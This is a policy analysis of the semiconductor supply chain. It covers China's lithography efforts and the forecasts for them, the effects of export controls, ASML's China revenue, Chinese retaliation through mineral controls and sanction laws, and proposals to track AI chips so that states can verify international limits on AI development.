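Twenty-five machines by the end of 2027 would be few compared with the 343 immersion scanners that Chinese companies have bought from ASML, but they would matter more for AI chips. If each did half the work of ASML's NXT:1980i, together they would do the work of about 12 of those scanners, and SMIC needs only 6 to 17 for its current 7 nm and 5 nm capacity. Even if the new machines aligned layers poorly, they could print the coarser layers and free ASML's scanners for the finer ones.

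### The EUV prototype

Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that engineers in a secure Shenzhen laboratory had completed a prototype EUV machine early that year. Their team included former ASML employees, some working under false names. The machine fills nearly a whole factory floor and produces EUV light, but by December 2025 it had not made a working chip. Reuters' sources said the engineers had salvaged parts from older ASML machines and bought others second-hand. The article also reported that some export-restricted components came from Nikon and Canon.

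The prototype's main weakness is its optics, because the engineers can't get mirrors like Zeiss's. A research institute in Changchun found a way to bring the light into the optical system, but the system still needs a lot of refinement. The light is also weak. Tom's Hardware reports that a Harbin group's EUV source has reached about 100 watts, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. It also reports that another Chinese team, under former ASML specialist Lin Nan, converts 3.42 per cent of its laser's energy into EUV light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5 per cent.

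In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, presented another light source, said that 90 per cent of its components were Chinese, and promised a commercial version in three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the light source performs far below what a fab needs. Ahn Jin-ho, an EUV specialist at Hanyang University in Seoul, told Jo that such announcements may be meant to persuade the United States that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon, another Korean professor, pointed to pressure on state-funded projects to show results. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* advises caution because rumours of Chinese advances in lithography have circulated for years and proved false.

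A light source is only one part of a scanner. ASML had a working EUV prototype in 2001, but its customers first sold chips made with EUV machines in 2019, 18 years later. If China took as long from its 2025 prototype, it would reach that point in 2043.

### Forecasts

Most disagreement about dates arises because forecasters are predicting different events. A prototype could make one working chip ten years before a fab uses such machines for large-scale production. TNW's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade* reports the forecasts from the bank UBS. Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang thinks China will develop its own advanced lithography chipmaking tools* reports those from Nvidia's Jensen Huang and describes him as too optimistic.

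| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Tom's Hardware | Widespread production use of Chinese immersion scanners | Unlikely before 2028–2029 |
| UBS | Immersion scanners in high-volume manufacturing | 2028–2031 |
| Jensen Huang | Advanced Chinese lithography machines | By 2030 |
| AI Futures Project | Immersion scanners in large-scale use for 7 nm chips | 2032–2038, median 2035 |
| Chinese government target | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
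| People close to the EUV project | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| UBS | A viable alternative to ASML's EUV machines | Not within ten years |
| AI Futures Project | EUV machines in large-scale use for 5 nm chips | 2037–2044 |

AI Futures Project explains its method most fully. It finds a past stage of ASML's development that resembles China's present one and adds the time that the rest took:

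*forecast year = year China reached the stage + years from that stage to production*

The paper treats the Yuliangsheng scanner of 2025 as similar to ASML's machines of 2007. ASML shipped the NXT:1980 eight years later, and TSMC began making 7 nm chips with immersion scanners three years after that. At the same pace, Yuliangsheng would ship a comparable scanner in 2033, and 7 nm production on such scanners would begin in 2036. The EUV prototype most resembles demonstration machines that ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008, 12 to 14 years before TSMC began making 5 nm chips. Adding the same gap to 2025 gives 2037 to 2039 for 5 nm production. The wider ranges in the table come from repeating the calculation from the start of each country's industry instead of from a particular machine.

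UBS compared patents on light sources and lasers, and placed China where ASML stood in 2004, 15 years before EUV production. Adding 15 years to 2026 gives 2041, close to the AI Futures Project's range. But both methods assume China will develop at ASML's pace, so their agreement adds little confidence in either estimate. Patents are also weak evidence about whether a whole machine can run in a fab.

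China could move faster because it already knows which approach worked. ASML tried xenon in its light source before settling on tin, and Chinese engineers can skip that step. They also have former ASML staff, foreign parts to study and generous state funding. AI Futures Project adds that AI systems could help with simulation and with writing the millions of lines of software in an EUV machine. But Chinese suppliers lack Zeiss's decades of experience, and American controls on other equipment make it harder to test a scanner on advanced wafers. These obstacles matter less for immersion scanners, which may therefore arrive before AI Futures Project's median forecast of 2035. China looks very unlikely to reach commercial EUV production before 2030, because it would have to solve the optics and then get through fab testing in three years.

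### Newcomers outside China

Canon, which sells mainly older types of lithography machine, is trying to avoid complex optics. Its nanoimprint machine presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist, which hardens in that shape, so it needs no Zeiss lens or EUV light source. But the stamp touches the wafer, and dirt or damage on the stamp can spoil one chip after another. FACTA's *絶対王者ASMLの牙城を崩すキヤノン* (2026) calls the machine, developed over about ten years, a test of whether Canon can grow much further in chip equipment.

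Two American start-ups are developing new light sources for lithography. xLight wants to generate EUV light with a particle accelerator and feed it into ASML's scanners. If this worked, the scanners would be more productive, but ASML would still be the only company selling them. Substrate is trying to build a complete lithography machine that uses X-rays. If it succeeded, American chipmakers would no longer need ASML for their finest layers, and the United States could block sales of the machine to China without Dutch cooperation.

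All of these projects would give chipmakers in allied countries more choice. They would do little for China, because Canon needs Japanese permission to export and the start-ups need American permission. Some power over lithography could move from the Dutch government to the Japanese or American government, which might use it differently.

Researchers at Tsinghua University want to make EUV light with a particle accelerator, in a ring 100 to 150 metres around, and have reportedly received funding for a test site. Success could remove China's need to copy ASML's light source, but China would still lack the mirrors and the precise stages that move the mask and wafer.

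### Whether controls speed up substitution

Reinsch, Whitney and Schleich argue in *The Double-Edged Sword of Semiconductor Export Controls* that American controls have "turbocharged" China's efforts to do without American machines. They say Chinese fabs no longer trust American suppliers, so the fabs design production lines without them and turn to local companies or toolmakers in third countries. The paper recommends limiting further unilateral controls and giving allies reasons to join common ones. Two American toolmakers, Applied Materials and Onto Innovation, funded the paper.

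*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a later paper from the same think tank with funding from RAND, disputes that account. China set out to replace foreign machines long before the modern controls began in 2018. A 2015 government roadmap called for local suppliers to provide half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines by 2020, an immersion scanner by 2025 and an EUV machine by 2030. The paper finds that China advanced fastest in industries such as solar cells and electric cars, where no controls applied. In chips, China did better in design and manufacturing than in equipment.

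That comparison can't show that controls slow progress, because governments tend to control the technologies that are hardest to copy, and China would advance slowly in those anyway. The paper says that technical complexity predicts progress better than controls do. It does show that China pursues self-sufficiency with or without controls, which leaves open how much the controls speed up that effort.

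In the paper's data, research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers grew very fast both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021, so it doesn't show a sudden boom either. CSIS suggests that the controls of 2022 and 2023 gave Chinese fabs another reason to buy local machines, but also cut local toolmakers off from American parts and experts. Chinese fabs were meanwhile rushing to stockpile foreign machines, which may have temporarily reduced demand for local ones.

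Sales figures give the design-out argument more support. Chinese companies' share of the world market for polishing machines rose from 1.5 per cent in 2022 to almost 11 per cent in 2023, just after the United States introduced its main controls. Piotech gained nearly all of its share of the chemical vapour deposition market in 2023 and 2024. An equipment executive told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers now "have no choice" but to keep trying local machines. Fear of controls can have the same effect. The memory maker YMTC began replacing American equipment in 2019, before any significant American control applied to it, and had more than 800 people working on this full-time.

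Subsidies, a boom in fab construction and improvements in the machines could also explain part of the rise. A better test would compare Chinese fabs under American restrictions with similar fabs that could still buy freely, before and after October 2022, but CSET's data don't record the buyers. Baek and colleagues' econometric study of Japan's 2019 controls found that Korean companies with the right skills expanded production without spending more on research. The Chinese pattern looks similar. Controls probably sped up purchases of Chinese machines where these were already nearly good enough, as in etching and polishing, and did much less in lithography, where no Chinese machine was close.

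### Older scanners and local rivals

If fabs turn to local machines when they lose foreign ones, continued sales of foreign machines could hold local toolmakers back. @lithos_graphein argues that letting China buy some immersion scanners blocks any start-up there from ever developing a similar one. A fab that can order an ASML scanner will not risk its production on an unproven machine, so the start-up never gets the customers and test data it needs. SMEE's 90 nm scanner fits this argument because it found few if any buyers while ASML was selling better machines freely, but the machine's own faults may explain that just as well.

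A fab could buy all its scanners abroad and still meet the rule that half of all new equipment must be Chinese. Lithography takes up nearly a quarter of equipment spending, so the fab would need to buy two-thirds of its other equipment from local suppliers. As long as ASML can sell to China, chipmakers can meet the rule with the kinds of machines that Chinese companies already make well.

The state and the threat of future controls can create a first customer for a new toolmaker even without a ban. SMIC, for example, began testing the Yuliangsheng scanner while Chinese fabs were importing about 90 ASML scanners a year. Aishengna's immediate problem also seems to be parts rather than orders. If ASML's sales stopped tomorrow, Chinese fabs would want far more than the 20 machines Aishengna hopes to build in 2027, and Aishengna could not supply them.

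A ban would help Aishengna more over several years, as a captive market could pay for better machines and fabs would have to find and fix the machines' faults. Continued sales do harm sooner, because each NXT:1980i that ASML delivers can print AI chips once the fab has installed and tuned it. The choice depends partly on how long the United States and its allies need their lead to last. A government has good reason to stop the sales if it cares most about the next three years, since Aishengna could not replace them in that time, but it has more reason to let some continue if it wants to keep China dependent into the late 2030s.

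## Lost sales, retaliation and the cost of keeping control

A wider ban would cost toolmakers much of what they earn in China, and China can retaliate by withholding materials and using its own laws. The controls will last only as long as the governments that impose them accept the lost sales and the retaliation.

### What toolmakers earn in China

ASML reports both system sales, which cover machines, and total sales, which also include service and upgrades. News articles often confuse the two. China accounted for 41 per cent of system sales in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, according to ICTbusiness' *ASML Expects Orders to Surge in 2026* (2026). Caixin Global's *ASML Expects China Revenue Drop Following Backlog Fueled Surge* (2026) puts China's share of total sales at 29 per cent in 2023, 36 per cent in 2024 and 33 per cent in 2025, but the 2025 figure is the share of system sales, and the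 2023 figure may be too. ASML (2026) expects China to provide about 20 per cent of total sales in 2026.

The table applies these shares to the totals in ASML's *Financial performance* and to the company's October forecast for 2026.

| Year | System sales | China's share | Machines sold to China | Total sales | China's share | All sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | €21.8 billion | 41% | €8.9 billion | €28.3 billion | 36% | €10.2 billion |
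| 2025 | €24.5 billion | 33% | €8.1 billion | €32.7 billion | | |
| 2026, expected | | | | €44–45 billion | About 20% | About €9 billion |

China's share of ASML's sales has fallen mainly because other customers are buying far more. Sales to China in 2026 should be only about an eighth lower in euros than in 2024. The 2024 figures imply that service and upgrades in China brought in roughly €1.2 billion, in line with the usual estimates. A ban on servicing alone would therefore cost ASML much less than a total ban, which IO+ says could put up to $9 billion of annual sales at risk.

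Chinese demand is hard to predict. In July 2025 ASML still expected China to provide about 25 per cent of that year's revenue. In 2026, China's share of its system sales rose from 14 per cent in the second quarter to 23 per cent in the third, according to The Vanguard USA's *ASML CFO says MATCH Act bill would backfire on China*.

The other large toolmakers also sold more in China after the controls began. CSIS found that the combined Chinese revenue of Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA grew faster than their revenue elsewhere in every year from 2016 to 2024, although the 2024 figure was partly an estimate. Tokyo Electron and the Japanese test-equipment maker Advantest also did better in China than elsewhere. Chinese fabs were buying early because they expected tighter rules, so some of this revenue would otherwise have come in later years.

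The United States lost some factory work because of its controls. CSIS found that the three American toolmakers' sales in China were 1.1 times US exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2016, 1.6 times in 2021 and 3.1 times in 2024, because the companies increasingly shipped from plants abroad. Industry sources told CSIS that much of this shift began as a legal way to avoid rules that covered only goods leaving the United States. KLA and Applied Materials have expanded in Singapore, and Lam Research has built its largest plant in Malaysia.

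### Whether Chinese sales pay for the lead

Toolmakers and other critics of the controls argue that revenue from China pays for the research that keeps them ahead. If a ban takes away that revenue, they will develop new machines more slowly, and Chinese competitors will find it easier to catch up. A rough estimate of the effect is

*research at risk = refused sales × share not resold elsewhere × research spending as a share of sales*

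ASML spent 14.4 per cent of its sales on research and development in 2025. If it lost €9 billion of Chinese sales, found no other buyers and kept spending that share, its research budget would fall by €1.3 billion, or 28 per cent of the 2025 total. If other customers bought half of those machines, the cut would be about €650 million.

If ASML lost its Chinese sales, it would not have to cut research in proportion. Its gross profit (sales minus production costs) was 52.8 per cent of sales in 2025. At that margin, €9 billion of Chinese sales would yield about €4.8 billion in gross profit, almost exactly what the company spent on research. Its operating profit, after research spending, was €11.3 billion. ASML could therefore have lost its entire gross profit from China, spent just as much on research and still earned about €6.5 billion. It returned €8.5 billion to shareholders that year, so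 losing China would probably reduce those payouts before it reduced research spending. A smaller toolmaker with thinner margins would be less able to absorb such a loss.

ASML can also sell more to other customers, at least for now. It says it will not be able to meet all the demand for its machines in 2027 or 2028 (CNA, *Chip tool giant ASML nudges up outlook as AI-driven demand outruns supply*, 2026). The shortage extends beyond EUV to immersion scanners. ASML plans to increase its capacity for these by 30 per cent in each of those years, partly because new memory chips need more of them. Some of the capacity now used for Chinese orders could therefore supply other buyers, though they may want newer models than the NXT:1980i.

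ASML would have found it harder to replace sales lost to a ban on exports to China in 2025. It reported that demand for machines to make ordinary chips was weak outside China and that stronger Chinese orders had made up for it. If the AI boom ended, ASML could again lack other large buyers, and a ban could leave it with unused capacity.

Research spending gives the argument little support so far. ASML raised its research spending from €4.3 billion in 2024 to €4.7 billion in 2025, while China's share of its system sales fell by eight percentage points. ASML's *Q1 2026 financial results* (2026) and *Q2 2026 financial results* (2026) report spending of €1.2 billion and €1.3 billion, which puts the company on course for about €5 billion this year. But this is a weak test, because ASML has lost little Chinese revenue in absolute terms. The controls have so far changed what China buys more than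 how much it spends. The MATCH Act could be the first measure to take away a large part of that revenue.

ASML's executives also warn that a ban would speed up Chinese competition, but its chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, doesn't seem to expect a serious rival soon. In Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'* (2026), Fouquet says Chinese companies would be more motivated if they lost access to ASML's machines but would still have "a very, very long way to go".

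### Why China dominates refining

China's strongest means of retaliation is its control over the supply of metals that chipmakers and their suppliers need in small amounts. It has that control mainly because it built the refineries, and much less because of its mineral deposits.

Producers recover gallium as a by-product of turning aluminium ore, which contains traces of it, into alumina, the raw material for aluminium metal. An alumina plant needs extra equipment to extract the gallium, which is worth little compared with the alumina. China made about 99 per cent of the world's primary low-purity gallium in 2025. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which measures how concentrated production is by country, is 9,804, up from 9,401 in 2020, because the last producers elsewhere stopped, as Akimitsu explains.

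Germanium is also mostly a by-product, mainly of zinc production. Higher germanium prices give zinc companies little reason to mine more ore, so new supply depends largely on plants that recover germanium from existing material. According to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026), the US Geological Survey names China as the leading producer and exporter of germanium metal but doesn't give China's share.

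The rare earths are 17 metals so chemically similar that separating them takes many repeated steps. By Akimitsu's figures, China mines 69 per cent of the world's supply but processes 90 per cent, so some ore from other countries passes through Chinese plants. Mining and refining are even more separate for cobalt, which is mined mostly in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, while China refines 79 per cent of it.

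Other countries could therefore produce these materials if they built the plants. Building them would take several years, and investors would risk China lowering its prices again once the plants opened. Governments may have to guarantee a price or buy the output themselves.

### The mineral controls of 2023 to 2025

In August 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium. The United States had imposed its main chip controls ten months earlier, and the Netherlands and Japan had just adopted theirs. China later added antimony, a metal used in flame retardants and some semiconductors.

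In December 2024, after the United States widened its chip controls again, China retaliated with a two-part notice. According to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), the first part bans exports of all dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses, to American military users or for military purposes. The second generally bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States and tightens checks on graphite.

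China put seven rare earths under export control in April 2025, during a dispute over American tariffs, and broadened the restrictions that October. After Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea later that month, China suspended the October measures and the second part of the 2024 notice. The suspensions were due to end in November 2026, but China has extended them briefly:

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Next date |
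|---|---|---|
| Export ban on gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Suspended | 27 January 2027 |
| Rare-earth controls of October 2025 | Suspended | 10 January 2027 |
| General licence requirements for these materials | In force | |
| Ban on exports to American military users | In force | |

The wider trade truce between China and the United States also expires on 10 January, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). China had just threatened to retaliate against the American rule on renting AI chips abroad, but it still extended the minerals suspension. The extension lasts only two months, so China can soon reconsider. It is unclear whether China will also ease its restrictions on rare-earth exports to Japan, according to BOL News' *China extends key mineral export relief in U.S. trade dispute*.

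The controls quickly affected supply. Gallium prices rose sharply and buyers began looking for sources outside China, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends ban on rare earth exports to the U.S* (2025). Evertiq's *China suspends ban on gallium and germanium exports to the US* (2025) reports that the full ban caused shortages in the United States and that some companies brought in material through third countries. China therefore had the same resale problem that the United States has with AI chips, and metal is even harder to trace once a processor has melted it or mixed it with other supplies.

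The rare-earth controls seem to have had more political effect. The Straits Times reports that they helped push Washington to back down in the 2025 trade war. They had this effect partly because they reached beyond chips to the rare-earth magnets used in cars, wind turbines and weapons.

### Where the materials go

An accelerator's logic die is mostly silicon, so a gallium shortage would not directly stop TSMC from making it. Gallium goes into gallium arsenide and gallium nitride chips, which handle radio signals and convert electric power. Data centres use such parts in their power supplies and optical links. Germanium goes into optical fibre, infrared lenses and silicon-germanium, a material that chipmakers use in some transistors.

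Chipmaking machines depend more on rare earths. The motors that position the wafer in a scanner use strong magnets containing neodymium and often dysprosium. Etching machines often have a coating made with yttrium to resist the plasma, and some fabs polish wafers with cerium oxide. A toolmaker that lost these materials would have to redesign parts and retest them with its customers.

The quantities are small, however, because ASML sells only a few hundred lithography machines a year, while carmakers need magnets for millions of vehicles. ASML and its suppliers could therefore store enough to last a long time at modest cost, and governments could give them priority in a shortage. A higher price would hardly matter, but running out could stop production.

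China also dominates production of some less publicised materials. According to Akimitsu, China produces 87 per cent of the world's silicon metal, which refiners purify for wafers, and 79 per cent of its tungsten, which fabs use for some of the electrical connections on a chip.

### Chinese law against foreign sanctions

China can also penalise companies for obeying American law. It built up these powers from 2020 through a list of "unreliable" foreign entities, rules to block foreign laws and a law against foreign sanctions. In April 2026 it added two broader regulations, which Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) describes.

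China's Decree 834, on supply chains, lets authorities investigate a foreign company that interrupts normal business with Chinese companies or discriminates against them, and then restrict its trade and investment. The wording is broad enough to cover a company that withholds essential components because of its own country's export controls, according to *Caught in the Crossfire*, a commentary from the research firm Trivium China. A procedure issued in June lets China's commerce ministry open a case on its own initiative or after a complaint, according to Mondaq's *China's Mechanism For Industrial And Supply Chain Resilience And Security* (2026).

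Decree 835 covers foreign laws that apply outside the country that made them. The justice ministry can declare such a law improper and forbid anyone in China to obey it. Foreign companies that help carry it out risk being put on a Malicious Entity List and facing frozen assets, fines and trade bans. Chinese companies can also sue them for damages.

Suppose the Netherlands misses the MATCH Act's deadline and the United States applies its own law to ASML's service work. The conflict could then develop in four steps:

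1. ASML stops sending parts and engineers to an advanced SMIC fab because American law now requires a licence and US officials refuse it.
2. China's justice ministry declares the American rule improper and orders everyone in China not to comply.
3. ASML's Chinese subsidiary and its local engineers can obey the order only by breaking the American rule.
4. If they don't obey it, SMIC can sue ASML in a Chinese court, and the government can freeze ASML's assets in China.

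ASML would be somewhat safer if the Dutch government refused the licences under its own law. A Dutch rule on exports from the Netherlands is not extraterritorial in the usual sense, so Decree 835 would fit it less well. ASML would still risk an investigation under Decree 834. The Netherlands therefore has a practical reason, as well as one of principle, to make the decision itself. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) reports that the Dutch foreign minister made the argument of principle in Beijing in November.

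China has begun to use these powers, but selectively. It put 67 entities, mostly American defence companies, on the unreliable list in 2025, up from three in 2024. In May 2026 it issued its first order under the older blocking rules, against US sanctions on five Chinese companies. It also invoked Decree 835 in May and August to stop cooperation with European Union investigations, according to Tulsa Today's *Risk to Businesses in China* (2026), which reproduces an American government notice.

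That notice, issued on 30 November, warned companies about six Chinese decrees. *US warns firms of six Chinese decrees* (Stan, 2026) reports that one of them, Decree 842, lets the state license a protected foreign chip design without its owner's consent in a national emergency. Another, Decree 839, threatens companies that move their purchases of critical minerals away from China, which could discourage the diversification that would weaken China's mineral controls.

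Trivium China expected most companies to be safe for now, because punishing them would drive away foreign investment. China has even more reason to spare ASML, whose machines its fabs cannot replace. It could more easily punish a maker of etching or cleaning equipment that has a Chinese competitor. The threat of retaliation also depends on how much business a company still has in China. If a partial ban left ASML's sales to older fabs intact, the company would still have much to lose. After a complete ban, China could still seize assets and restrict staff, but it could no longer threaten future sales.

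### Ordinary chips and memory

A ban that reached older fabs would also affect buyers in other countries. China's integrated-circuit exports were worth $256.75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 103.9 per cent from a year earlier (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). But the average value per unit rose by 95.8 per cent, so the number of chips grew by only about 4 per cent (2.039 ÷ 1.958 = 1.04). The export figure also includes chips from foreign-owned plants in China, and the June text of the MATCH Act would largely exempt those plants.

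A ban on new machines would have little immediate effect on these exports because existing fabs would keep running. It would mainly stop them from expanding. ASML says the extra Chinese demand it saw in 2026 came mostly from logic fabs serving the domestic market, so buyers abroad might lose only part of the planned output. CSIS notes that companies elsewhere have held back from building older kinds of fab because they feared a Chinese glut. A ban could encourage them to invest, but they would need scarce equipment and several years to replace the missing supply.

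Ending service could hurt sooner, especially in memory. The June text covers the facilities of CXMT and YMTC, which make ordinary memory as well as more advanced products. CXMT has 9 per cent of the DRAM market. If poor maintenance cut its output by a third, the world would lose 3 per cent of its supply. Prices would then have to rise by about 10 per cent to balance the market, assuming buyers reduced their purchases by only 0.3 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in price. Computer and phone makers, and AI companies in the countries imposing the ban, would pay more. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron would gain from the higher prices.

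### How fast each side's measures work

The two sides can hurt each other on very different timescales. The table combines the evidence on Chinese retaliation with the earlier findings on chips, memory and machines.

| Measure | When buyers feel it | What could replace the supply |
|---|---|---|
| Allies refuse AI chips | At once | Smuggled chips and rented computing now; more Chinese chips over several years |
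| Allies refuse high-bandwidth memory | When stocks run out | Chinese memory, with output growing through 2028 |
| Allies end scanner service | Perhaps 12–18 months; later if fabs have spare parts | Local engineers and parts from other machines |
| Allies refuse new immersion scanners | Over several years, as China needs more capacity | Chinese scanners, in large-scale use between 2028 and 2038 on published forecasts |
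| China refuses gallium or germanium | When stocks run out | Shipments through third countries soon; new refineries after several years |
| China refuses rare earths | When stocks run out | New processing plants and redesigned parts after several years |
| China penalises foreign companies | At once | No substitute; the company must change its conduct or leave |

China's mineral controls work faster than a ban on scanners because factories use up materials continuously, while a scanner lasts for decades. But the mineral controls are easier to overcome in the long run. Companies outside China already know how to refine gallium and separate rare earths, whereas only ASML knows how to build an EUV machine. China therefore has more leverage than the allies in a dispute lasting months, but loses that advantage to them if the dispute lasts a decade.

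If the MATCH Act becomes law before the end of December, China can let its suspensions of mineral export restrictions lapse within weeks. Allies would have until May 2027 to adopt their own controls if the final text gives them 150 days, or until August if it gives them 240. China could therefore harm them economically before they had blocked any additional machine sales. The allies could reduce that risk by stockpiling minerals now, while exports continue. A reserve of gallium and germanium would be fairly cheap because each product needs so little, but it would have to last until new refineries opened.

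## Using the narrow supply chain to verify limits on AI

If states agreed to limit dangerous AI development, each would want proof that the others weren't secretly training a forbidden system. Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips, so inspectors could provide much of that proof if they knew where nearly all of the chips were and what they were used for. Only a few factories make these chips, so inspectors could count them as they leave and track them from there, which is far easier than finding them years later.

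### Following a chip from the fab to the data centre

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate the most advanced AI chips. They would rather track chips than search for secret data centres, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and few of them hold AI chips. Combined with later proposals, their approach works roughly like this:

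1. Inspectors at memory fabs record how many HBM stacks leave and where they go.
2. Inspectors at logic fabs do the same for accelerator dies.
3. At the packaging plant, inspectors compare the dies and stacks that arrive with the modules that leave. Each module gets a unique number.
4. A registry records every sale. If a module disappears, its last recorded holder is responsible.
5. Inspectors confirm that the module has reached a declared data centre.
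6. They return to check that it is still there, until its owner destroys it under supervision.

Counting at several steps makes cheating harder. For example, a packager that receives a million HBM stacks and puts eight in each module can start 125,000 modules and, at a yield of 80 per cent, finish 100,000. If it registers only 90,000, it has to explain the other 10,000. It might claim that 35,000 modules failed instead of 25,000, so inspectors have to count the scrap as well.

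Inspectors wouldn't need to check every chip in a data centre. If 5 per cent of a site's registered chips were missing, a random check of 60 would have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip (1 − 0.95 to the power of 60). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) also favours random audits, and suggests that a registry could start with reports from six companies: Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta.

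### A draft agreement between the United States and China

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that studies the risk of human extinction from advanced AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full treaty text with commentary. The treaty would stop states from building AI far more capable than humans until they could do so safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for it doesn't exist.

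The United States and China would lead the coalition, and each could veto its decisions. Members would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared data centre. Members would have 120 days to register these groups and would then update the register at least every 90 days.

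The limit of 16 follows from the time a training run takes:

*training time = operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved)*

Sixteen H100s running at half their full speed, using 8-bit numbers, do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. They would reach 10²² operations in a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could train a small model but would struggle to train a forbidden one.

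Article VI of the draft covers production. Monitoring would start at the HBM and logic fabs and continue through testing, packaging and assembly until someone installed the chips in a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The article also sets rules for trade:

| Goods | Sales to members | Sales to non-members |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Presumption of approval, with tracking | Presumption of denial |
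| Machines for making AI chips | Only if the United States and China both agree | Presumption of denial |
| Other chips at 28 nm or below, and machines for making them | No restriction | Only with authorisation and tracking |

Scher and colleagues treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips because an AI chip is typically useful for only a few years, whereas a fab can produce new ones for many years. They worry most about a country that joins the agreement, builds a chip industry with imported equipment and then withdraws. Before approving a sale of machines, the United States and China would therefore assess the risk that the buyer would divert them or leave the agreement. They could also cap the world's annual output of AI chips, so that no member could build up enough capacity for a quick breakout.

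The rule on machines covers transfers within a member state as well as between members. Read literally, it would let China block an ASML delivery to an American fab, and let the United States block one to SMIC. That would be a large concession for the United States, which now decides such questions with its allies. The draft also leaves the list of machines to an annex. Immersion scanners could fall under either the second or the third row of the table, so negotiators would face the same problem of where to draw the line as in today's export controls.

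Taiwan presents another difficulty, because TSMC makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognise Taiwan as a state. The draft cites nuclear inspections as a precedent. Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but admits inspectors under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

A simpler agreement would stop all production of AI chips. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, argue that rivals could easily check this themselves, since satellite images and electricity use can show whether a fab has closed. They see no technical obstacle to verifying a shutdown, but think that methods for inspecting working fabs still need significant development. However, the world would lose the useful work new chips could do, which is why the draft agreement keeps a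 production ban as a fallback.

### The comparison with nuclear supply

These proposals draw heavily on nuclear controls. The IAEA inspects nuclear sites, and members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agree to export nuclear material and processing equipment only under IAEA safeguards. Belfield proposes a similar "Secure Chips Agreement", under which countries could import large numbers of advanced chips only if they accepted inspections of their AI industry.

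Belfield argues that chips should be easier to control than dual-use nuclear goods. Each dual-use good on the lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate nuclear exports, has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI chip supply chain have one to three. The nuclear figures date from 2019 and also appear in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The comparison is strongest for EUV machines and weaker for steps that Chinese companies can now do themselves.

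Verification depends on more than the number of suppliers. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* points out that nuclear material gives off radiation that border guards can detect, while a crate of accelerators looks like any other electronics. Inspectors would also have far more objects to track. The IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities with about 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, but the world already has some 20 million advanced AI chips. But chips lose value much faster than enriched uranium, so a state that stops receiving new ones soon falls behind.

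The nuclear record is mixed. India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons without joining the treaty, and North Korea left it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still calls the system the most successful available model for preventing catastrophic misuse of a technology. That record may be good enough for controls meant to slow the spread of AI, but not for the purpose of the draft agreement, because Scher and colleagues believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be as dangerous as a large nuclear war.

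### Chips already sold and falling compute needs

Counting chips at the factory does not account for those that have already left. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) use data from Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think investigators could identify the owners of many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, enough for a hundred hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. Smuggled chips are especially hard to trace because they often lack sales records.

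Satellites can help detect the larger sites. A data centre with 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual for a building of its size. With 1,000 H100s, the cooling resembles that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, a program that looked for data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. A state that tried to hide a site might conceal more than 10,000 chips.

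If every new chip went into the registry, the number of hidden chips would shrink as they wore out. But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing power. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. If a fifth of the hidden chips fail and the compute needed falls threefold every year, about half the chips remain after three years, but each does the work that 27 did before. The hidden stock is then about 14 times as useful for training as at the start.

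The limit of 16 H100s would have to fall at the same rate. If it fell by a factor of three each year, it would be about five chips after one year, two after two years, and less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor individual chips and eventually ordinary computers. The draft agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues think such bans are normally a bad idea, but they don't think limits on chips could last without one.

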